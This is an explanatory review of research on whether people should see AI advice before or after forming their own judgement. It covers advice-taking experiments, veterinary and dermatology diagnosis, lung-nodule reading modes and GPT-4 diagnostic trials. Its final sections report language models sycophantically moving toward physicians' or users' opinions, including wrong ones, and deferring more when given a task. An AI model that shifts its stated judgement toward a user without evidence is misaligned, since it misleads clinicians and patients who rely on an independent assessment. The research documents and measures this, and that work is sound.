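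The participants were students guessing dates they mostly didn't know, and an experienced doctor reading an X-ray has firmer opinions. But if the result carries over to doctors, a hospital where they see the AI's reading first cannot recover independent judgements by asking them afterwards what they would have thought without it. The hospital would also have to be careful about treating a doctor's agreement with the AI as a second opinion.

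### Pushing away from advice

Seeing advice early does not always make people stop looking for other cues. In experiments by Rader, Soll and Larrick, people who saw typical advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who guessed first. In their age-guessing study, the advice was the median guess of a separate group, although participants knew only that it came from another survey taker. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people who saw this advice first had less confidence in it than people who had already guessed, the opposite of what Koehler and Beauregard found. In another of the five studies, the advice-first group was more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to search for additional cues.

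The quality of the advice probably explains part of the difference. When advice is the median, many independent guesses fall close to it. Someone who guesses 41 and then hears 40 feels confirmed and stays near 40, while someone who starts from 40 and feels obliged to adjust may end up at 36 or 45. Advice far from what most people would guess has the opposite effect, because few independent guesses fall near it and people who start from it tend to stay near it. In a study of 1,232 people, some participants received very high or very low advice, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. The advice-first group stayed too close to this bad advice and also lost accuracy by moving away from good advice. People who judged first were more accurate overall, though both groups did better than people without advice.

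Koehler and Beauregard's adviser was a single student whose guesses were often far from everybody else's, so this explanation predicts a strong pull towards those guesses. It does not fully explain the opposite results on confidence, and the tasks also differed in other ways. Algorithmic advice can also produce this pull. Almog cites a 2023 experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people adopted an algorithm's answers significantly more often when they saw them before forming their own beliefs.

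With an AI tool, the push away from typical advice would matter least, since the doctor would mostly have given a similar answer anyway. The pull is more worrying because it is strongest when the tool's output is unusual, and an unusual output may be a discovery or a serious mistake.

### AI summaries of product reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested order effects with AI-written text. They asked 278 adults in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of rubbish bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the summary or the reviews first. After each of the three sources, participants rated how they felt about the product and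 how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales.

Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summary with positive and negative reviews. The researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's own summaries, changing fast autofocus to slow, for example, but kept the structure the same.

The main measure was how far a rating moved in the direction of a source as soon as that source appeared. Summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points on average and purchase intent by 0.61. Putting the summary before the reviews increased its effect by 0.50 points for attitude and 0.44 for purchase intent (standard error 0.06 for both). The regression coefficients imply these shifts in attitude for someone with an average prior rating.

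| | Summary seen before the reviews | Summary seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Average of the two | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Most of the order effect came from negative summaries. A seller's description is usually flattering, which may have left ratings more room to fall than to rise.

In a second analysis, which pooled summaries and reviews, showing the summary first raised the average shift by 0.25 points for attitude and 0.22 for purchase intent. Wang and colleagues treat this as support for their hypothesis that whichever source comes first has more influence. The pooled result cannot establish that, because putting the summary first also puts the reviews second. If being first had helped both sources equally, the two effects would have cancelled out. The researchers' exploratory breakdown by source is more informative,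 because it shows that summaries had much more influence when seen first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position.

A sensible reader might show some of this asymmetry, because reviews offer details that a summary leaves out, while a summary adds less for somebody who has just read reviews. But the summaries described customers' views in general and participants had read only four reviews, so the overlap was far from complete. In half the cases the two sources contradicted each other, and even then the summaries had little effect. Conflict increased the shift in attitude towards the reviews by 0.67 points and the shift towards the summary by only about 0.08. The belief-adjustment model would predict recency for both sources here, because participants answered after each step and the evidence was mixed. Participants evidently trusted the reviews more, which the model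 accounts for only through the person's rating of each item.

The experiment also provides some evidence on whether people reopen a judgement. Many ratings did not change, so the researchers analysed separately whether people revised their ratings and, if they did, by how much.

| Attitude ratings left unchanged | Sources agreed | Sources conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI summary | 55% | 46% |
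| After the reviews | 43% | 23% |

When the sources agreed, summaries were less likely than reviews to prompt any revision, but people who did revise changed their opinion about as much after either. We would expect this if the main obstacle were the effort of reopening the question. The evidence for that is weak, though, because people whose opinion has just been confirmed have no reason to change it, and a five-point scale hides small changes. The figures also include the first source each participant saw, which had nothing to conflict with yet, so they probably understate the effect of conflict.

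The published models compare these immediate shifts, not the final ratings between the two orders. A negative summary might lower a rating by a point and a half but have little effect on the final rating if favourable reviews then raised it again. The experiment therefore shows that an early summary has a large immediate effect, but it is less clear how much of that effect remains after people read the reviews. On a real shopping site, many people may read only the summary.

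Like the students guessing dates, participants could not reliably report what had influenced them, and they often failed to notice the summaries' effect. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%.

### Confidence in the first answer

If people keep their first answer because they believe in it, they should hold on to it more firmly the more confident they are. The results of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, mentioned earlier, fit this. In that study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles. When the AI's answer differed from their own, they adopted it 82% of the time if their confidence was 1 out of 5 and 36% of the time if it was 5. The odds ratio for adopting the AI's answer was 0.58 for each extra point of confidence (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

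The analysis controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so the result is not simply due to confident students having better answers. Students' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Before seeing the AI's answer, they got 37% of the puzzles right, with an average confidence of 3.66. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but when it disagreed with them and was right, they gave a wrong final answer 35% of the time.

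The sample was small, and the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment. They also measured confidence rather than manipulating it, so some other difference, such as how hard a puzzle looked, could explain part of the association. Still, the direction is plausible, and it would mean that the effect of a human-first workflow depends on how confident the user is. A doctor who enters 30% as a guess may be willing to change it, while one who is sure of her 30% may hardly consider the tool's answer, whether or not she has good reason to be sure.

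## Showing AI findings before or after a clinician reads an image

The experiments on order described so far mostly used students or members of the public. A clinician's training might make the order matter less, or make the first answer harder to change. Fogliato and colleagues ran their veterinary experiment partly for this reason. The earlier comparisons they cite all used lay participants and had mixed results. Asking for the human judgement first slightly improved accuracy in one study, reduced reliance on wrong AI advice in another, and had no detectable effect in a third.

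### Veterinary radiologists and dog X-rays

The 19 radiologists worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI tool. Eleven used the AI-first workflow and eight used the human-first one, and both groups had a median of nine years' experience. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays and decided whether each of 33 findings was present, for a total of 1,320 decisions per person. The researchers included many images on which experts had disagreed, because advice can influence people more when the answer is unclear.

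Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of decisions in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. The gap looks small because the AI flagged only 11% of the findings, and most of the agreement was that a finding was absent. The effect of order is easier to see in findings that the AI flagged and in those just above or below the confidence threshold for a flag.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
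|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Findings reported at 55–59% AI confidence (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| Findings reported at 60–65% AI confidence (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Estimated jump in probability at the flag threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The screen marked a finding with a red triangle if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. A finding at 61% is only slightly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so without the triangle radiologists should report the two at similar rates. In the AI-first group, the probability of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the 60% threshold.

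The human-first group's jump was 0.11, even though these radiologists gave their provisional answers without seeing any triangles and rarely changed them. Much of that jump probably comes from how the statistical model fitted the data. The difference between the groups, 0.13, is a better guide to the effect of order near the threshold, and it is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The evidence for the overall difference of 71% against 65% is weaker. Its one-sided p-value was 0.07, which counts as significant only because the researchers had set the significance level at 0.1.

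The order mattered less for critical findings, which need immediate care. The AI-first group reported 67% of the critical findings the AI flagged, and the human-first group reported 65%. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The gap was also larger for findings on which radiologists often disagree (73% against 64%) and close to zero for the rest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings. They chose this breakdown after seeing the main results, so the analysis needs to be replicated, but it is consistent with participants' comments. Most of those who answered a question about the AI's helpfulness said it had been most helpful with minor or incidental findings.

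### Few second thoughts

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing it. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding that it had not flagged. They kept their answer in about 95% of cases where the AI disagreed with them.

The human-first group made about 1,160 decisions on flagged findings (11% of 10,560), so the 47 additions raised the share they reported by about four percentage points, from roughly 61% to 65%. If the AI-first radiologists would also have reported about 61% on their own, seeing the flags from the start raised their share by ten points, about two and a half times as much. This rough estimate assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, which is a strong assumption with 11 people in one and eight in the other.

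The pre-set answers of "no" and 0% make the reluctance to revise harder to interpret. About three quarters of the likelihood answers were still at 0% at the end. With 33 findings to consider for each image, a radiologist may leave "no" beside a finding she has never thought about. In the human-first workflow, that untouched "no" counts as her initial judgement. If the AI flags the finding and she leaves the answer unchanged, she may have considered the finding and still disagree, or she may not want to go back through the form. The form was the same in both workflows, so it doesn't explain the difference between them by itself. But the effect of order might be smaller with a form that started blank and required an answer to every question.

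### Accuracy when the AI was right and wrong

The AI-first group was right on 91% of decisions, the human-first group on 90% and the AI alone on 94%. These figures are high because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who left the form untouched would have been right on 93% of decisions, more than either group.

Other measures avoid this problem but show little difference between the two orders. In the AI-first group, 42% of the findings that radiologists reported were really present, compared with 39% in the human-first group and 52% for the AI alone. The AI-first group missed 16% of the findings that were present, the human-first group missed 17%, and the AI missed 18%. None of the differences between the two groups was significant.

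The group that followed the AI more did not do clearly better, though we might expect it to if the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. The reason is that it also followed the AI more when the AI was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings experts were least likely to disagree about, which therefore had the most reliable reference answers.

| Accuracy of the radiologists | AI-first | Human-first |
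|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the AI's output first was worth two points when the AI was right and cost four when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the gain and the loss cancel out when

2*p* = 4(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 2/3. On these figures, AI-first is the more accurate order for any tool that is right more than two thirds of the time, and human-first is better for a worse one. The standard errors range from one to four points, so the true break-even point could be quite far from two thirds. The reasoning still applies to other tools. A change of order that makes people follow the AI more will help or hurt depending on how good the AI is, and a hospital can't read the answer off an experiment with somebody else's tool.

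The AI-first radiologists also agreed more with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.55, compared with 0.49 in the human-first group. Some of the extra agreement may have come from the flags they had all seen rather than from independent judgments.

### Time, second opinions and satisfaction

The two workflows took almost the same time on average, 189 and 191 seconds per image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the human-first workflow to be much slower because it adds a step. But the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, and with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a minute. The human-first radiologists also often spent very little time on the AI's output once it appeared, which would keep the added step short but limit how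 much they gained from the advice.

The researchers also asked radiologists whether they would want a colleague's opinion before finalising each diagnosis. When AI-first radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the human-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend heavily on a few people. If the pattern is real, disagreeing with the AI made the AI-first group doubt themselves more than the human-first group did. A hospital that uses the human-first order and wants disagreements to prompt a second look may have to require one, because its radiologists may not ask.

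The human-first group liked the tool less. They called it useful for 17% of images, against 36% in the AI-first group (p = 0.11). The gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and about 30 for the last five. On a seven-point scale of whether the AI had made them faster, the AI-first group averaged 4.2 and the human-first group 2.5, although both took about the same time. The effort of reopening a finished judgement may explain the lower ratings. One participant described having to ignore the AI's false flags as "an extra step".

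All the participants worked for one company. They saw a single image of each animal, without its medical history, and knew that their answers would not affect its treatment. They might have been more careful with a real patient, and the results for critical findings suggest that more care would reduce the effect of order.

### Skin diagnosis by doctors and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the order on many more people. In one experiment, 623 members of the public looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each photograph and could list up to three possibilities. Everyone judged 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them in the public's version and on an average of 9.5 in the doctors'.

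The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups, combining two orders with four ways of presenting the AI's diagnosis. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by a language model. Each group had about 78 lay people and 19 doctors.

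Every participant judged the image twice. Those in the human-first groups judged it alone and then with the AI's advice. Those in the AI-first groups judged it with the advice, and then the researchers hid the advice and asked them to reconsider. This extra round gave everyone the same number of decisions, but it meant that AI-first participants made their final decisions without the advice on the screen, whereas a real AI-first tool would keep the advice visible.

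In the human-first data, the AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The doctors had a much harder task, and the advice raised the share of cases in which they listed the correct disease first from 11.5% to 33%.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The first row of the table compares the final decisions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second row, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients, compares the answers each group gave while it could see the AI.

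| Human-first accuracy minus AI-first accuracy | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | +0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.6) | −2.0 points (−9.1 to 5.0) |
| Answers given with the AI visible | +0.7 points | +0.2 points |

The second row is the fairer comparison, and it also shows almost no difference between the orders, so the hidden advice in the second AI-first round cannot explain the similar results. For lay people, the confidence interval rules out all but a small effect of order on final accuracy. For doctors, it is consistent with a difference of several points in either direction.

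Hiding the advice changed the AI-first groups' average accuracy by only 0.2 points for lay people and 2.3 points for doctors. Most participants probably kept the answer they had given with the AI's help. The students in Koehler and Beauregard's study similarly found it hard to set aside a guess they had already seen.

### Testing the case for human-first

Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue for the human-first order, because people in the AI-first groups seemed to defer to the AI more. They classed a participant as "deferential" if the person's final answer was never right when the AI was wrong. Putting the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among doctors who read the language model's explanations. The researchers call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see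 the AI's.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, and the universities' accounts of that version make the same case. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department at Columbia University (Columbia DBMI), explains that doctors' ability to catch the AI's errors depends on thinking for themselves first. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a tool that would apply this by requiring a diagnostic hypothesis from the user before suggesting other conditions to consider.

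The evidence from doctors is weaker than these descriptions imply. With about 19 doctors in each group, a 19-point gap amounts to three or four people. When the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and experience, the gap fell to 12 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 29, p = 0.15). The adjusted gaps were 10 points with heat maps and 9 with similar images, neither of them significant, and there was no gap when doctors saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence.

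For lay people, the adjusted gaps with the four types of explanation ranged from 7 to 10 points. None was significant (p-values from 0.067 to 0.17), but all four were in the same direction, and each separate test uses only part of the data. Averaging the gaps as if they were independent gives about 9 points with a standard error of about 3, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The same rough calculation for doctors gives 8 points with a standard error of about 4.5, which could be chance. Seeing the AI's findings first therefore probably made lay people more deferential, and it may have done the same to doctors.

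The label "deferential" is also crude, particularly for doctors. Each doctor typically saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI completely, and who was right 11.5% of the time on every kind of image, would have about a 70% to 80% chance of getting all of these wrong. She would then count as deferential if she got any other image right. This affects both orders, so it doesn't create a difference between them, but the label often identifies doctors who found the images difficult. This problem also helps explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). People who are often wrong are more likely to be wrong on the images the AI got wrong, even if it didn't influence them.

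The doctors' low starting accuracy raises similar doubts about the finding that they resisted the AI's mistakes. Wrong advice hardly affected them, but their accuracy had little room to fall. Lay people started much higher. When advice came with a language model's explanation, correct advice raised their accuracy by 13 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21. Without an explanation, correct advice raised it by 9 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15. Columbia DBMI gives the same 13 and 21 for the published version.

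Even if seeing the AI's findings first does make people more deferential, this may not have hurt the doctors in this experiment. The AI was right about 80% of the time. With its help, doctors ranked the correct disease first in about a third of cases and included it among their three answers in about 60%. They seem to have often listed the AI's diagnosis but ranked something else above it. Most would have scored higher by deferring more, so underreliance was the bigger problem here, and asking doctors to commit to their own answer first does nothing to fix it.

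Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, for both groups. Their analyses of order report overall accuracy and the share of deferential people, but not accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong. The claim is plausible, since the veterinary radiologists showed that pattern. But overall accuracy was about the same in both orders, so any extra mistakes on those cases must have been roughly offset by extra correct answers on the others. In the public's version, the AI was right on five of every six images, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those images would offset a five-point loss on the rest.

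The study's accuracy results therefore don't support having the clinician read the image first. A good reason to use that order is to get a human opinion the AI hasn't influenced, for example so that someone notices if the tool performs worse on new patients than it did in testing. The experiment doesn't measure how valuable such an opinion is.

### Second and concurrent readers

Radiologists were comparing the two orders long before language models could explain a diagnosis. Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on scans, has been available for decades and can work as a second reader (human-first) or a concurrent reader (AI-first). *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that developers had validated most commercial tools for one of these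 two uses. It also describes a "first reader", where the radiologist checks only the AI's results, and reports that no such system was yet licensed for clinical use. In this section, AI-first refers to the concurrent reader, where the radiologist still examines the whole scan, and not to the "first reader".

Using AI as a second reader should add to reading time because the radiologist has to go through the marks and dismiss the false ones. Using it as a concurrent reader may save her some searching, but she may also search less carefully where there are no marks.

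*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of lung nodules on CT scans. Nodules are small round spots, some of which are early cancers. In each study, the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. The table shows sensitivity, which is the share of real nodules they found, and the change in reading time with AI.

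| | Second reader | Concurrent reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without AI | 21% to about 73% (5 studies) | 64% to 72% (3 studies) |
| Sensitivity with AI | 38% to 86% | 80% to 84% |
| Average change in time per scan | 78 seconds longer (3 studies) | 11 seconds shorter (2 studies) |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | 58 seconds shorter to 213 longer | 499 seconds shorter to 476 longer |

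Neither change in reading time was significant, but the estimate for the concurrent reader is less certain than the one for the second reader. The increase for the second reader is about what we would expect from adding a step, and its wide interval mostly reflects the small number of studies. Radiologists in the reviewed studies generally took 135 to 235 seconds per scan without AI, so an extra 78 seconds would lengthen the work by between a third and a little over a half. The interval for the concurrent reader runs from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost, on a task that normally takes two to four minutes. This estimate of 11 seconds comes from only two studies, which give almost no information about how much results vary between hospitals, so it is practically uninformative.

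Gleeson and colleagues cite several studies that directly compared showing AI findings during the clinician's first read (concurrent reading) with showing them after it (second reading). Concurrent reading was faster and performance was only minimally poorer, but the studies often tested a single task. For lung nodules, Gleeson and colleagues describe the evidence as limited and the results as varied.

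This seems to conflict with the veterinary experiment, where the human-first order took no longer. The veterinary radiologists spent very little time on the AI's output, which may partly explain the difference. Checking marks for nodules is also a different task from reviewing a list of 33 findings, because each mark requires the radiologist to look at a spot on the scan and decide whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel.

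### Which mode finds more nodules?

AI clearly helped radiologists find nodules. Singh and colleagues pooled three studies and estimated that AI increased sensitivity by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 18). The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation could not account for the same radiologists reading the same scans twice. The estimate also combines the two modes.

The table gives no reason to think that either mode finds more nodules. The lower end of the sensitivity range rose by 17 points with a second reader and 16 with a concurrent one, and the upper end rose by about 12 points with both. This comparison is very rough, because the radiologists and the scans differed between studies. The studies of second readers also date from 2010 to 2021 and include much older software, while the concurrent ones date from 2020 to 2022. For the same reasons, the narrow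 range of sensitivity with concurrent readers, 80% to 84%, may not mean that they are more dependable.

Singh and colleagues suggest using a second reader where missing a nodule would be most serious, such as on a patient's first screening scan, and a concurrent reader where radiologists have many scans to get through. Their own data give some support to the advice on time but none to the advice on sensitivity. The direct comparisons that Gleeson and colleagues cite support both parts, although the difference in performance was minimal. A hospital would have to decide whether a slightly better chance of finding a nodule justifies more than a minute of a radiologist's time on every scan, when she might find more disease by spending that time on another patient.

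Radiologists using AI may also report more false alarms, which can lead to another scan or even an invasive procedure. In four of the five studies that counted false nodules, radiologists reported more of them with AI, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan. In the fifth, they reported slightly fewer. Singh and colleagues did not compare false alarms between the modes. If radiologists dismiss the AI's marks more readily after they have read the scan, as the veterinary results suggest, using AI as a second reader would produce fewer false alarms but also help radiologists find fewer additional real nodules.

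AI's effect on reading time also depends on the patients. In one of the seven studies, the scans had an average of 9.5 nodules each and radiologists needed almost ten minutes per scan even without AI, so Singh and colleagues left that study out of the pooled estimate. Gleeson and colleagues report that in breast screening, AI shortened reading times for normal cases and slightly lengthened them for abnormal ones. Most people who attend screening are healthy, so a tool that slows radiologists down in a study of scans with many nodules could save them time in a screening programme.

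All seven studies were retrospective. Radiologists reread old scans, and their answers did not affect anyone's care. Singh and colleagues describe prospective evidence on AI in lung screening as limited. A screening programme could randomise new scans between the modes, follow the patients, and measure how many cancers each mode caught and missed, how many unnecessary procedures it led to, and how much of the radiologists' time it took.

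## When a language model gives the first or the second opinion

The software in the radiology studies marks the same spots in either order, because it works only from the image. A language model responds to everything in the conversation, including the doctor's opinion if she types it in. A human-first workflow still protects her judgement from the model's influence, but if she pastes her opinion into the chat along with the case, it can influence the model's answer.

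Suppose a model would estimate a 70% chance of pneumonia from the case alone, but estimates 50% when the prompt includes the doctor's own estimate of 30%. If she averages the two figures, she ends at 40%. Her weight of advice is 0.5, which looks balanced, but she has moved only a quarter of the way to the 70% she never saw. The smaller disagreement may also reassure her, although it is smaller only because her opinion shifted the model's estimate toward hers.

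### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in a trial of 70 physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The advice came from a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions for discussing diagnoses.

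The 27 AI-first physicians pasted each case into the chat and could read the model's analysis before answering. The analysis listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, such as further tests. The 43 human-first physicians answered with conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, then compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis. After reading the model's response, the physicians had to keep or revise their answers. A comparison was optional for AI-first physicians, so the two groups differed in more than the order.

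Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen points were for listing three plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and four were for the final diagnosis and next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 3. The interval is compatible with an AI-first advantage of up to 7.6 points, but with a human-first advantage of at most 1.7. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians and did not account for differences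 between sessions in their analysis.

AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16, p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This is about a third of a point out of four per case. The result is only suggestive because it was one of several secondary outcomes and the test treated all 254 cases as independent, although each physician contributed several.

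If the advantage is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Human-first physicians may have held on to weaker answers because they had already committed to them. Or the model may have given them less useful advice because its input included those answers. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because only the human-first physicians gave the model their answers at the start.

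The AI-first group was also faster, taking 631 seconds per case against 688 for the human-first group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). It grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six human-first physicians who had not always followed the instructions.

### Where the 75% came from

The trial had no separate group working without AI, so the score for conventional resources comes from the initial judgements of the physicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's. This limits both comparisons with that score.

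The same physicians' scores rose from 75% to 82% on the same cases, but some of that rise may come from taking a second look, which could have helped without AI. A second look can't explain the gap between 75% and 85%, which is between randomised groups. However, the human-first physicians knew they would get help and a chance to revise, so they may have put less effort into their first attempt. An earlier trial with the same cases and scoring provides some evidence against this. Physicians in that trial who had only conventional resources had a median score of 74%, so 75% was not unusually low.

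A third group could have settled the matter by answering, reconsidering without AI and answering again.

### How often physicians changed their answers

Everett and colleagues report that the human-first physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's analysis in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases, so one figure must be slightly off.) Of the 12 falls, 11 were by a single point, while 29 of the rises were by two points or more.

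The physicians were less stubborn than the 83 unchanged scores suggest. In 61 cases, the initial judgement had already earned full marks and could not improve. The score rose in roughly six out of ten of the remaining 85 or so cases.

The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, kept their answer about 95% of the time when the AI disagreed. The measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that recording an initial judgement does not always make it hard to change. The physicians had a few open questions to reconsider instead of a form with 33 findings, they had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers, and the model gave reasons. Any of these could have made them more willing to change their answers. Fourteen human-first physicians typed nothing into the chat beyond what the task required, yet all of them changed something.

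### Did the model anchor on the physician?

The researcher running the sessions noticed that the model's supposedly independent analysis often resembled the answers the physician had just pasted in. The team had not planned to study this. Afterwards they randomly sampled 29 encounters from each group, all on the same two cases, and counted how many of each physician's initial answers also appeared in the model's analysis. GPT-4o judged whether two phrases meant the same thing.

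The researchers compared the physician's list in each human-first encounter with the analysis that the model wrote after receiving it. AI-first physicians had not written a list beforehand, so the researchers compared the model's analyses in that group with the human-first physicians' lists.

| The model's analysis contained | Human-first (model had the physician's list) | AI-first (model did not) |
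|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 52% | 24% |

If the model had ignored the physicians' lists, the two columns would be about the same, because the cases and the source of the lists were the same. The gap in diagnoses is 14 encounters against one, which is too large to be chance.

The result could still overstate how far the model's judgement moved. A model that has just read "heart failure" may repeat the phrase when it would otherwise have written "cardiomyopathy", and GPT-4o may not have counted those as a match. The model also had to comment on the physician's diagnoses, so it may have listed some for discussion without thinking them likely. With five places to fill, it could include all three of the physician's diagnoses and still add two of its own. Some movement towards the physician's opinion is also reasonable,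 because that opinion is evidence. The sample covers only two cases, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the pattern.

None of these explanations would make the model's analysis independent, but they are relevant to whether it was worse, which Everett and colleagues did not test.

### A controlled follow-up

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this by giving GPT-4o the trial's cases with and without answers physicians had written in the trial, 20 times each. They again told it not to mimic the physician. With the physician's answers, the share of outputs that contained at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. Only the physician's input differed, so it caused the rise, though shared wording may account for part of it.

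To see whether this helps or harms, the researchers tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one condition, the model received an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis. In another, it received the same list without the correct diagnosis and with poor next steps, as if written by a physician who had missed the answer.

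The expert's list raised the share of outputs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this increase is copying, because the correct diagnosis was on the list. The misleading list lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. This is better evidence of harm, because a list that merely lacks the correct diagnosis gives the model no reason to drop that diagnosis. The prompt asked for only three to seven diagnoses, so diagnoses copied from the physician may have left no room for the correct one.

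The misleading list lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points. It lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points with reasoning switched off but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, and it had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. The anchoring in the trial may therefore be more typical of the GPT-4 generation of models than of later ones.

### Do newer models still shift?

Researchers usually study this problem under the name sycophancy, which means agreeing with users more than the evidence justifies. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured it in a way that resembles the weight of advice, except that the model is the one receiving the opinion. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim, and had other models estimate the probability that each reply expressed. They screened out prompts that contained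 new evidence. The score is a slope on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

change in the model's log-odds = (score / 100) × change in the user's log-odds.

A score of 0 means the user's opinion has no effect on the model's expressed belief, and a score of 100 means the model's expressed belief moves as far as the user's. For example, suppose a model puts the probability of pneumonia at 70% when the doctor seems to think it is 80%. The table shows the scores of four leading models in August 2026 and the estimate each score implies if the doctor seems to think the probability is 30% instead.

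| | Score in conversation | Implied estimate | Score when given a task | Implied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | 70% | +19 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | 67% | +18 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | 62% | +65 | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | 56% | +70 | 33% |

The implied estimates are only illustrations, because the scores are averages over general claims, not patients, but they show how much the form of the request matters. All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested deferred more when the user assigned a task than when she asked a question. A doctor who asks whether a patient has pneumonia may get a fairly independent answer, but one who asks for a discharge letter ruling it out may get the letter without objection.

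Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, examined why models change their answers. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a statement in favour of a wrong option. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all moved towards the wrong option, and moved further when the prompt attributed the statement to an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that the models were not just trying to please the user, but also treated the statement as evidence and gave it too much weight.

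Making a model more resistant to its user could also make it worse at accepting corrections. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered both kinds of adoption. A hospital that chose the more resistant model would get a more independent opinion, but the model would also be less likely to accept a doctor's correction.

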